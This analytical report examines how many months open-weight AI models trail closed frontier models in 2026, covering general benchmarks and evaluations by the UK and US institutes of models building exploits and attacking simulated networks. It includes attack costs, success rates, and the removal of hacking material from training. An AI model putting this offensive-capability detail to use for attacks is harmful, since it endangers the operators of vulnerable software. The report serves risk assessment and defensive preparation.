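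The score gap supports the longer figures. The average gap is 8 points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11. At 14 points a year, that interval converts to a lag of 6 to 9.5 months. On 28 May, K2.6 was 7.8 points behind GPT-5.5 Pro, which converts to 6.6 months, close to the 6.3 months the strict rule gives for that day. Epoch AI compares the average gap to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released 8.5 months apart.

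Epoch AI warns that its estimate may be too short, partly because open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks.

### Public and private benchmarks

The study of 17 benchmarks that found many self-reported scores from the early years also measured the difference between public and private benchmarks. It set thresholds on each benchmark, usually every five percentage points, and measured the time from when a closed model first crossed a threshold to when an open-weight model did. For example, R1 closed gaps of 4.3 months when it crossed several thresholds that o1-preview had been the first to cross. The study dated each gap by the release of the open-weight model.

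The study collected about 110 gaps from nine public and eight private benchmarks. By spring 2026, open-weight models were four to six months behind on the public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on the private ones. The lag on both kinds was shortest around January 2025, when R1 came out, and had grown since. The two sets have no benchmarks in common, so the shared pattern is some evidence that the trend is real.

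The researchers interpret the private figure as the age of the closed models that the best open-weight models now match. The figure probably overstates that age, because a single release can close several gaps at once. Suppose a new open-weight model raises the open-weight record on a test from 40% to 55%, and closed models had passed 45% a year earlier, 50% nine months earlier and 55% six months earlier. The study would record gaps of twelve, nine and six months, which average nine. The strict rule would give six, because it counts only the highest level the model reached. The public figure has the same bias, so the bias does not explain why the private figure is so much longer.

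An obvious explanation is that open-weight developers train towards public tests. Lambert had made a similar point independently a month before the exchange over CAISI. He presumes that leading Chinese developers focus slightly more on benchmarks than closed American ones do. They have a reason to, since they want to be seen as close behind the frontier. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, adds that it would be naive to attribute their position to this alone. Open-weight models are very far behind on WeirdML and ARC-AGI-2, but they do unexpectedly well on many other little-known tests.

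The public and private benchmarks also test different things. The public ones are mostly exam questions, contest mathematics and programming. The private ones include abstract puzzles, trick questions, research-level mathematics, unusual machine-learning tasks and long software projects. Open-weight models may be worse at unfamiliar or long tasks, which would make the lag longer on the private set even if nobody had trained models to do well on the public one.

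CAISI's two software tests come closer to a fair comparison because they cover the same domain. V4 Pro trailed Opus 4.6 by five points on the public SWE-bench Verified and by 16 on the private PortBench, which looks like the effect of training towards the public test. But GPT-5.4 mini, a closed model from OpenAI, scored almost the same as V4 Pro on both. PortBench may be a harder test that separates stronger models from weaker ones, or OpenAI may also have trained its small model towards public tests. The scores are consistent with both explanations.

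### Which way the errors run

Several other problems affect the estimates, and they don't all push in the same direction.

| Source of error | What goes wrong | Effect on the estimated lag |
|---|---|---|
| Training towards public tests | Open-weight scores on those tests are too high | Too short |
| Self-reported scores | Developers choose favourable settings | Too short if open-weight developers do this more |
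| Poor hosting | Open-weight scores are too low | Too long |
| Untested open-weight models | The open-weight match seems to come later than it did | Too long |
| Untested closed models | The closed model's lead seems to start later than it did | Too short |
| Lucky first scores | Closed models seem to reach a level too early | Too long if testers run more closed models |
| Leaked private tasks | Closed scores on those tests are too high | Too long |

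Hosting errors arise because an open-weight model has no single official service. Someone running a private benchmark may not want to send the questions to a Chinese developer, and may instead use another company that promises not to keep them. If that company has set up the model badly, the model's answers can be slightly worse in ways that are hard to notice. These errors affect private tests most, so they could explain part of the difference between the public and private figures.

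Even a correctly installed model can score poorly with the wrong prompt. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics without the prompt that Z.ai recommends, the scores were 5–10% lower. However, poor hosting is unlikely to explain CAISI's eight-month figure, because CAISI controlled the servers and reproduced DeepSeek's own GPQA Diamond score. That check would catch a serious fault but might miss a subtle one that appears only in long agentic tasks.

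If a benchmark has no result for the first open-weight model able to pass 50%, the estimated lag is too long because it runs until a later model passes. If the missing result is for the first closed model, the estimate is too short because the measurement starts late. The 17-benchmark study rejected a threshold when an untested model would probably have changed the gap substantially. Claude Opus 4.7 made the initial judgements, and the researchers overruled it in several cases, always to accept a result it had rejected. A different reviewer would have kept a somewhat different set of results.

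The first model to cross a threshold is more likely than others to have had a lucky run. Suppose ten closed models and two open-weight models all have a true ability just below 50%. At least one of the ten is much more likely than either of the two to score 50% by chance, and the lag is then measured from a release date that is too early. Testers usually run more closed models, so this makes the lag look longer. The researchers acknowledge the bias but did not correct for it.

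Private tests can also leak, and the clearest cases favour closed models. OpenAI had access to FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. The ARC-AGI puzzles pass through the closed developers' servers whenever someone tests their models. Both could make closed models appear to reach a level earlier than they did. But the study's private set also includes WeirdML, where one tester runs every model the same way, and open-weight models are far behind there too.

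Public tests therefore probably understate the lag and private tests probably overstate it, for mostly separate reasons. The researchers think the lag on real work is probably longer still, because developers also train on the kinds of tasks private benchmarks contain, and large closed developers have more business customers to learn from. They call this speculation and have little data on it.

### What accounts for two months and eight

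The Intelligence Index matches V4 Pro with Claude Sonnet 4.6, while CAISI matches it with GPT-5. These matches give the shortest and longest estimates of its lag, which are six months apart. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 scores 152.6 on the ECI and GPT-5 scores 150.0, a difference of only 2.6 points, which the frontier usually gains in about two months.

The rest comes from the release dates of the closed models. On the ECI, Gemini 3 Pro had passed the level of Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic's mid-sized model, three months before Sonnet 4.6 came out. An open-weight model exactly as good as Sonnet 4.6 would thus have been 5.2 months behind on the ECI in late April, compared with 2.2 months on the Intelligence Index. The closed frontier had also gained only 0.2 points between GPT-5 in August 2025 and Gemini 3 Pro in November. In April, a model just below GPT-5's level would have been 8.5 months behind, and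 one just above GPT-5 Pro's level 5.2 months. Small disagreements about V4 Pro's ability could therefore change its lag by three months.

The estimates disagree because they use different tests. V4 Pro is close to the best closed models in mathematics and science but well behind them in hacking, translating programs and abstract puzzles, so its rank depends on how much weight each set of tests gets. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) reports that the UK's AISI put V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind on cyber tasks alone.

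Epoch AI's four-month and six-month figures come from the same scores and differ only in how they treat near-ties. The difference between public and private benchmarks is the hardest to explain by known errors. Poor hosting, lucky scores and leaked tasks could all have lengthened the private figure, but no one has measured by how much, and CAISI still measured a lag of eight months on servers it controlled.

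## Cyber capability: the lag measured by the UK and US institutes

AISI and CAISI measure the lag in hacking separately because a general index predicts it poorly. In CAISI's 2025 tests, for example, Kimi K2 Thinking was close to GPT-5 in science and general knowledge but far behind it in hacking. AISI put the hacking lag at four to seven months in July 2026 and found little change in December. Over the same months, open-weight models went from stalling a third of the way through a simulated attack on a company network to sometimes completing a simulated attack on a better-protected network.

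### Preparation time

AISI describes the lag as preparation time for defenders. A model that can find security flaws helps people both fix and exploit them, but while the model is closed, its developer can let defenders use it first.

Anthropic planned one release around this idea. In April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it describes as the first AI model able to build sophisticated exploits (programs that use a software flaw to attack a computer) from start to finish on its own. Only trusted defenders received access, through Project Glasswing. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Defenders need to find a flaw well before open-weight models catch up, because someone still has to write a fix and users have to install it.

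### AISI's study of July 2026

AISI tests hacking ability with short tasks and with simulated networks. Each short task requires a particular skill, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a weak cipher. For this study, AISI used 70 of its 96 tasks to compare the new models with those it had tested earlier. Eighteen suit someone with a technical background but little security experience, 25 require one to three years' experience, 19 require three to ten years, and eight require more than ten. Each model had five attempts at every task.

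The simulated networks, which AISI calls cyber ranges, test whether a model can plan and carry out a long attack without help. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a company network of about 20 machines. AISI estimates that its 32-step attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model made ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each.

| Open-weight model | Closest closed model on short tasks | Lag | Closest closed model on The Last Ones | Lag |
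|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months | worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7 months or more |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months | Claude Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |

AISI's range of four to seven months fits GLM-5.2 on both the short tasks and the network test, but fits V4 Pro only on the short tasks. On the network test, V4 Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the closed frontier for hacking even when it came out.

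The short-task result is fairly robust. GLM-5.2 matched the two closed models at all four levels of difficulty, and the matches stayed the same when AISI used all 96 tasks and allowed 50 million tokens per task instead of 2.5 million per attempt. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has far fewer networks than short tasks. AISI also can't tell why a model stalls. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. It may have lacked the hacking skill for the next step or been unable to keep a long plan going.

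In earlier tests, AISI measured a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. It did not publish those tests, so outsiders can't check how similar they were to the newer ones. The lag is also clearly smaller only on the short tasks, because the lag of almost seven months on the network is still within the older range.

Like most estimates of the lag, the study measures only the past. GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro had matched closed models released up to February 2026. In April 2026, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen since it began testing in 2023. AISI warned that its result did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat those jumps. If the lag of four to seven months held, open-weight models would repeat them between August and November 2026.

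AISI also compared costs using the developers' advertised prices, though it ran the open-weight models through other providers, so its actual costs may have differed. An attempt of 100 million tokens on a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. An attacker could therefore make about 70 attempts with V4 Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5. The extra attempts would help a great deal with steps that the model occasionally completes, but not with steps that it can never complete. On short tasks that both models in a pair always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 $6.12, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and V4 Pro $0.28.

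AISI thinks it probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly, because it did not tune its setup to maximize their performance. But the networks were easier to attack than well-defended real ones, because they had no active defenders or defensive software, and models were not penalized for setting off alarms.

### CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2

CAISI published its own report on GLM-5.2 in the same month. It matched the model's general ability with GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and its hacking ability with Opus 4.6, which was a little over four months older. The hacking comparison agrees with AISI's result on short tasks.

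CAISI calculated the general and cyber scores separately, each with the one-parameter form of item response theory. The cyber score combines four benchmarks. CAISI also used three of them, Cybench, CVE-Bench and CTF-Archive, in earlier evaluations. The fourth is ExploitBench, developed by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University. It tests a model on 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. For each flaw, the model gets credit for up to 16 milestones on the way to a full exploit, which lets an attacker run any code on the target. CAISI's ExploitBench score is the percentage of all milestones the model reaches.

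The table gives CAISI's scores for ExploitBench, CTF-Archive and its two software tests. The Opus 4.6 scores come from CAISI's earlier evaluation of V4 Pro.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (building exploits) | 21 | – | 38 | 41 | 57 |
| CTF-Archive (hacking exercises) | 39 | 46 | 48 | 71 | 66 |
| PortBench (translating programs) | 42 | 60 | 61 | 78 | 80 |
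| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 75 | 79 | 87 | 81 | 90 |

GLM-5.2 only roughly matches Opus 4.6, since its solve rate on the CTF-Archive exercises was seven percentage points lower. The model was also much further behind the best closed models than a four-month lag might suggest. Mythos Preview, only two months newer than Opus 4.6, scored almost three times as high as GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench.

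Z.ai published no hacking results for GLM-5.2, but it described the model's coding ability as roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 when the models use similar numbers of tokens. CAISI agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for coding, in which it included hacking, but found the model weaker than Z.ai had suggested. On the private PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 19 points below Opus 4.8 and 18 below the older Opus 4.6. It did no better than V4 Pro, which had scored 44. On the public SWE-bench Verified, GLM-5.2 was only four points behind Opus 4.6. A developer's published coding scores are therefore an unreliable guide to results on other coding tests, and an even less reliable guide to hacking ability.

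GLM-5.2's lag was two months shorter in hacking than in general ability. This is weak evidence that the model was unusually good at hacking, because the two estimates are based on different tests, and the closed models they match it with were released only about two months apart.

CAISI switched off the closed models' outer safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests, to measure their full ability. The public versions have those safeguards on, so an attacker would get less from the closed models than CAISI did. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests, but it never refused in ten tests of exploit development.

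### The joint test of Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and said the weights would follow by 27 July. The two institutes tested the model together before then, but could run only a selection of their tests because of the way K3 was hosted. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) puts K3 above GLM-5.2 and well below the best American models, which it does not name. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, gives their average on ExploitBench as 76%.

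| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Best US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% on average |
| Full exploits, out of 41 | – | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached on The Last Ones, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete attacks on The Last Ones, out of 10 | – | 1 | 6 and 7 for the best two |

K3 reached about a third of the milestones on ExploitBench but never the last and most serious one, which the best American models reached for almost half of the flaws. K3 was close to leading closed models on many general tests, so its weakness was specific to exploiting flaws. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain this, because closed developers block the answers from which a rival's model could learn this skill.

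The institutes reported a score gap instead of a lag in months. They had to estimate K3's overall hacking ability from ExploitBench alone, so the estimate's margin of error was wider than for other models. CAISI had earlier scored GPT-5.5 at 41% on ExploitBench, compared with 32% for K3. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April, so K3 was at least three months behind on this test when its weights were due. The lag could be much longer, because an older closed model may also have scored 32%.

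Step counts can also overstate a model's progress. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* notes that the later steps take longer and demand more specialist knowledge, so a model that reaches step 17 of 32 has done less than half of the work. But the average doesn't show that K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. If its true chance of success is one in ten, an attacker who makes ten independent attempts has a 65% chance of at least one success, and 22 attempts raise the chance to 90%. The true chance is very uncertain, since one success in ten is compatible with anything from under 1% to about 45%.

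UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if it was directed to and given initial access. Four publicly released closed models had already completed The Last Ones. K3 was less reliable than the best of them, but its developer was about to publish the weights.

### GLM-5.3 and Epoch AI's cyber index

Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August. Anthropic compared it on ExploitBench with Mythos Preview, the model Anthropic had withheld from the public in April. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built a full exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. Those are success rates of 12% and 14%, too close to tell the models apart. On 100 tasks involving other open-source software, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4% and Mythos Preview in 6%. GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 had not succeeded in any.

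By this measure, an open-weight model had matched April's jump after about four months, at the short end of the range implied by AISI's July figures. It still trailed the best closed models, which had improved since April. In July the best American models had produced full exploits for 20 of 41 flaws, a far higher rate than 14%, although the institutes' setup may have differed from Anthropic's.

Anthropic sells closed models and gains from evidence that open ones are dangerous, but other testers also ranked GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models. Fasano and colleagues cite a September assessment by CAISI that reached the same conclusion. The security research firm Irregular tested the model on 13 multi-stage attacks, and it completed three at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that this was the best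 result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model.

The testers agree less about how far behind GLM-5.3 was. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry), published in October, put it six to seven months behind the closed frontier, based on a version of the ECI for hacking. Part of the difference from Anthropic's estimate of four months may come from the date the lag is counted back from. Six to seven months before mid-October was mid-March to mid-April, about when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Six to seven months before GLM-5.3's release in August was January or February, when the best closed models were much weaker at building exploits. The tests also differ, since Anthropic's two benchmarks cover only exploits.

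Epoch's figure doesn't establish that open-weight models are further behind in hacking than in general ability. It looks longer than the four months Epoch had estimated for general ability in May, but that estimate used the lenient rule for near-ties, and the strict rule gave six months.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the removal of hacking material

On 23 October 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is K3 with much more reinforcement learning. Moonshot promised the weights by 4 November in its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, and also described an attempt to limit the model's hacking ability before anyone could download it.

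Moonshot had noticed that this ability rose steadily as it trained the model further. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the company traced the rise to security material in its general training data and to security tasks in its reinforcement learning. It removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks. To measure the effect, it also trained a version with nothing removed and gave both models an internal test of building exploits for recently disclosed flaws, with three attempts at each task.

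| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the removal | 90.5% |

The removal doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but it undid only about 27% of the improvement Moonshot had made over K3 in the 99 days between the two releases. At that pace, the loss equals about four weeks of progress. The 27% is calculated on the logarithmic scale that item response theory uses, where the odds of solving a task are 0.5 for K3, 4.3 for the released model and 9.5 for the version without the removal.

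It also did not lower the level available to attackers, at least on this test. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, by Moonshot's own count, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, another open model, scored higher than the released K3.1 Pro. The most capable open-weight model determines the lag, so one developer's restraint does not limit attackers unless the other developers follow.

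Moonshot justified the release by saying that K3.1 Pro remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. It did not want open weights to advance the absolute frontier of hacking ability. It also argued that open access helps defenders, such as those checking old software that rarely gets a security review. Maier takes the argument seriously but notes that outsiders can't check the comparison, because Moonshot made it on an internal benchmark.

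In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported an independent comparison of the two models on three new simulated networks with stronger security than the older ones. Mythos 5 was at the closed frontier when it was released in June, but Anthropic now has more capable models. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) gives AISI's results for each network.

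| Simulated network | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Doing Life: the attack starts inside a small company network with basic protections | 3 of 10 attempts complete; average step 20 of 23 | 2 of 10 attempts complete; average step 19 of 23 |
| Doing Life Advanced: the attack starts outside a better-protected version | 1 of 10 attempts complete | none complete; best attempt reached step 21 of 23 |
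| Zero Energy: a secured network with no known way in | 0 of 12 attempts complete | 0 of 12 attempts complete |

K3.1 Pro came out about four and a half months after Mythos 5, and its weights were published just under five months after Mythos 5. Both lags are within the range from July, and AISI concluded that the gap had stayed roughly the same.

Ten attempts are too few to detect moderate differences. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 7% to 65%, and two in ten with 3% to 56%. The lag could also be longer than the one measured here, which is based on the age of a single closed model with similar results. An older model such as GPT-5.5 might have done as well on these networks. Older closed models would also have to be tested to establish when they first reached K3.1 Pro's level.

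AISI's result is consistent with Moonshot's statement that K3.1 Pro trailed closed models at least three months old. It does not confirm the 81%, because AISI tested attacks on networks, not exploit development. It also shows that K3.1 Pro was still a capable attacker after the removal. AISI tested the model as Moonshot released it, and it refused none of the tasks. Each complete attack on the Advanced network cost about $42.

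### Why a steady lag can still raise the risk

If the lag stays the same, open-weight models improve as fast as closed ones did a few months earlier. Progress at the closed frontier has been speeding up. In November 2025, AISI estimated that AI hacking ability was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 had revised this to every 4.7 months, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded the faster trend, and it is unclear whether that was a single jump or a new rate.

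The effect is easiest to see if ability means the length of task a model can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need. With a constant lag,

open-weight level = closed level × 2^(−lag / doubling time)

Suppose the lag is five months and the best closed model can now complete a ten-hour task. The next table shows what happens over a year at each of AISI's two rates.

| Doubling time | Closed now | Open-weight now | Closed in a year | Open-weight in a year |
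|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 10 hours | 6.5 hours | 28 hours | 18 hours |
| 4.7 months | 10 hours | 4.8 hours | 59 hours | 28 hours |

At the faster rate, open-weight models are further behind closed ones in ability at every point, yet after a year they can complete much longer tasks than at the slower rate. Defenders would have five months to prepare in both cases, but at the faster rate they would have to prepare for a larger increase in ability.

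Open-weight models' test results have also improved. In CAISI's tests, the first version of DeepSeek-R1 solved 16.7% of the Cybench exercises, and DeepSeek-V3.1, from later in 2025, solved 40%. In June 2026 the best open-weight model stalled on average at step 11 of The Last Ones. By November, anyone could download a model that completed an attack on a better-protected network in three out of ten attempts. Moonshot's rule of staying behind closed models does not prevent this increase, because the level it permits rises whenever closed developers release a more capable model.

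Closed models have meanwhile moved further ahead in absolute terms. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra models solved Zero Energy, the network that neither K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 could solve, in every run that AISI completed. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports an average success rate of 59% on one of its suites, up from 27% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI expects open-weight models to match the abilities of today's closed frontier models during 2027.

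Some of the risk also falls outside the preparation time, because software keeps changing. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested whether GLM-5.3 could exploit flaws in Firefox after Mozilla had published the fixes but before users had received them. In a controlled setting, it succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October, each time within 48 hours and for about $1,000 of compute. Similar attempts against Chrome failed despite around $100,000 of spending. The researchers make no claim about whether attackers or defenders will gain more from open-weight models overall. They recommend keeping fixes private until ready to ship and then delivering them faster, since even weekly updates might leave attackers enough time.

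## Kimi K3, Kimi K3.1 Pro and the general lag in the second half of 2026

Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, 64 days after a closed model first reached the same score on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, because no better open-weight model had appeared. Both figures are shorter than most earlier estimates. K3.1 Pro beat the best closed models on some coding tests but scored about half as much on some science tests.

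### Announcements and weights

Several developers now sell access to a model before they publish its weights, and the model is closed until then. The last column gives the lag on the day the weights came out, which Raschka measured on the Progress Index.

| Model | Total parameters | First available | Weights public | Lag when weights came out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | 753 billion | 13 June | 16 June | – |
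| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 2.8 trillion | 16 July | 27 July | 95 days |
| GLM-5.3 (Z.ai) | 753 billion | 14 August | later, after a delay | – |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | 2.8 trillion | 23 October | 4 November | 64 days |
| Ergo (Amazon) | 1.1 trillion | 1 December | 1 December | 175 days |

Z.ai gave GLM-5.2 to paying subscribers three days before everyone else, according to Dataconomy. *Z.ai’s open-weights GLM-5.2 beats GPT-5.5* (2026) gives its size.

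Kimi K3 was the largest open-weight model yet, with almost twice as many parameters as DeepSeek V4 Pro. Moonshot AI published the weights on 27 July (Cross, 2026, *Moonshot AI Kimi K3 Scores 57 on Intelligence Index*). The company conceded in its announcement, *Kimi K3*, that the model trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall. This was more modest than its own test results. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) counted 35 benchmarks in Moonshot's comparison, and K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12.

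Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, according to SemiAnalysis. The model card, *GLM-5.3*, says Z.ai built it on the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that all the improvement came from later training. K3.1 Pro was likewise made by training K3 further. On Z.ai's own coding benchmark, GLM-5.3 completed 34.5% of tasks, compared with 29.5% for Opus 4.8 and 39.5% for Fable 5. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports these scores and says Z.ai delayed releasing the weights because of the model's hacking ability.

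Amazon published Ergo's weights on the day it announced the model. Customers can download them from Hugging Face (Millward, 2026, *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity*).

The gap can change sharply when a model's weights are released. On 27 October, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Claude Opus 5.5 first on version 5 of its Intelligence Index, with 58 points. K3.1 Pro had 46, but its weights were not yet public. The best models with public weights, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, had 32 points, fewer than Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 5.5 with 36. The gap that day was 26 points, and it fell to 12 when Moonshot released K3.1 Pro's weights eight days later.

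### From 64 days to 93

K3.1 Pro scored 337 on the Progress Index. The first closed model to score at least as high was Claude Fable 5.1, on 1 September. The lag is measured from that date, so it grows by one day every day until a better open-weight model replaces K3.1 Pro.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released in November, scored 368, so K3.1 Pro was 31 points behind it on 3 December. The release did not change the lag, which depends only on when closed models first reached K3.1 Pro's score of 337.

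Kimi K3's lag was 95 days on 27 July. If K3 had remained the best open-weight model until 3 November, the lag would have grown to 194 days, and K3.1 Pro would have cut it to 64 days on 4 November. GLM-5.3 or DeepSeek V4.1 Flash may have shortened the lag in between, since both scored at least as high as K3 on the Intelligence Index.

The wait for a better open-weight model than K3.1 Pro could be long. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) links to a report that Z.ai's GLM-5.5, expected in November, may not launch until 2027. If no better open-weight model comes out before the end of January, the lag will reach five months.

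Ergo scored 323, only 14 points less than K3.1 Pro, but on 3 December it was 177 days behind Claude Fable 5, the first closed model at its level, which was released on 9 June. This is the lag for American open-weight models, and it matters to organisations that will not use a Chinese model. It does not change the general lag, because anyone who can download Ergo can also download K3.1 Pro.

Ergo's result also shows how sensitive K3.1 Pro's lag is to small errors. Fable 5 matched Ergo but not K3.1 Pro, so it must have scored at least 323 and less than 337. If K3.1 Pro had scored no higher than Fable 5, which would have taken a drop of at most 14 points, its lag on 4 November would have been 148 days instead of 64.

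### Uneven results

Amazon tested Ergo against other models on public benchmarks and on tasks from its own businesses, whose data it kept out of Ergo's training. The table shows some of the scores from Amazon (2026), in per cent. GPT-5.5 was about seven months old at the time, while GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 were from the current generation.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | GLM-5.3 | Ergo | Kimi K3.1 Pro | GPT-6 Astra | Opus 5.5 |
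|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 69.2 | 69.5 | 74.2 | 77.9 | 71.2 | 71.3 |
| AutomationBench-AA (work in business software) | 47.3 | 62.2 | 70.0 | 73.3 | 68.5 | 69.5 |
| Terminal-Bench Science (research tasks) | 6.3 | 5.7 | 21.3 | 35.7 | 67.9 | 61.2 |
| Amazon's own tasks | 55.3 | 44.3 | 65.4 | 58.6 | 80.8 | 85.3 |

On the first two tests, K3.1 Pro and Ergo scored higher than both current closed models. But DeepSWE barely separates GPT-5.5 from GPT-6 Astra, so a lead there is weak evidence that an open-weight model has reached the frontier. On the research tasks, GPT-6 Astra scored more than ten times as high as GPT-5.5, and the two best open-weight models scored between them, as they did on Amazon's own tasks. Amazon chose those tasks, and they may favor Ergo, but this would not explain why K3.1 Pro trailed Opus 5.5 by 27 points.

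K3.1 Pro beat GPT-5.5 on all four tests. If GPT-5.5 fairly represents the closed frontier of late April, K3.1 Pro was less than six and a half months behind on each test when its weights came out. Because GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 had high scores on the two harder tests, the lag on those could be anything less than six and a half months.

Artificial Analysis found a similar pattern. K3.1 Pro scored 67% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests coding and other command-line work, the highest score of any model. But it scored 45% on research-level physics problems, where GPT-6 Astra scored 72%, and 37% on a refined version of Humanity's Last Exam, where Opus 5.5 scored 68%.

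K3.1 Pro was further behind Anthropic and OpenAI on Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, a coding test that requires more judgement. Its 60 tasks involve choosing an architecture, spotting hidden risks and recognising when technically correct code should not be shipped. K3.1 Pro scored 16.7%, about half of Fable 5.1's 32.2%, although it had matched Fable 5.1 on the Progress Index. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 50.6%. Gemini 4 Argon, from Google, the other leading closed developer, scored 16.1%, about the same as K3.1 Pro.

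### The ECI and the length of tasks

K3's early ECI result put it further behind than the Progress Index did. *On Kimi K3*, by the blogger thezvi, reported a preliminary, unofficial score between Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, which would place K3 about six months behind OpenAI and Anthropic. Counting back Raschka's 95 days from 27 July gives 23 April, about when OpenAI released GPT-5.5. Thezvi himself estimated a lag of at least four months, and most likely six. He thought K3 was closer to the frontier in its later training than in its pretraining, and that its published scores overstated its ability because Moonshot had run every test at maximum effort.

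Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the ECI score gap at five points on 1 September, a lag of 4.3 months at the recent rate of 14 points a year. The gap had averaged eight points in the first five months of 2026, but Mozilla measured it only five weeks after K3's weights came out, when a gap is usually near its smallest.

Mozilla also estimated the lag from data collected by METR, a research organisation that measures how long a task an AI model can complete. METR records how long human experts need for each task, then finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. This length is the model's time horizon. Mozilla fitted trends to the horizons of open-weight and closed models and found a lag of about 4.4 months. With the horizon of closed models doubling every 5.5 months, the ratio between the two is

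2^(4.4 / 5.5) ≈ 1.74

Mozilla gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours. An open-weight model 4.4 months behind it would therefore have a horizon of about seven hours.

The estimate uses a natural unit, hours of human work, but Mozilla calls its fit a simplified reproduction of METR's method. Mozilla also found that the horizon of open-weight models doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both doubling times are right, the lag would shrink from 4.4 months to zero in about 11 months, because open-weight models would start 0.8 doublings behind and gain 1/3.9 − 1/5.5 ≈ 0.075 doublings a month. This is a reason to doubt that both trends will continue, because a developer can't overtake others just by copying their advances.

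A model with a 12-hour horizon fails half of the 12-hour tasks and succeeds at some longer ones, so the horizon doesn't support Mozilla's summary that either kind of model is adequate for tasks under eight hours and neither is for tasks over twelve. Opus 4.6 was also seven months old by September, and several stronger closed models had come out.

### Does the catch-up time halve with each era?

Cloutier and colleagues divide the history of language models into three eras and use new tests for each, because models eventually score near the top on the old ones. In each era they measure how long open-weight models took to match the first closed leader. They conclude that the time has halved from one era to the next.

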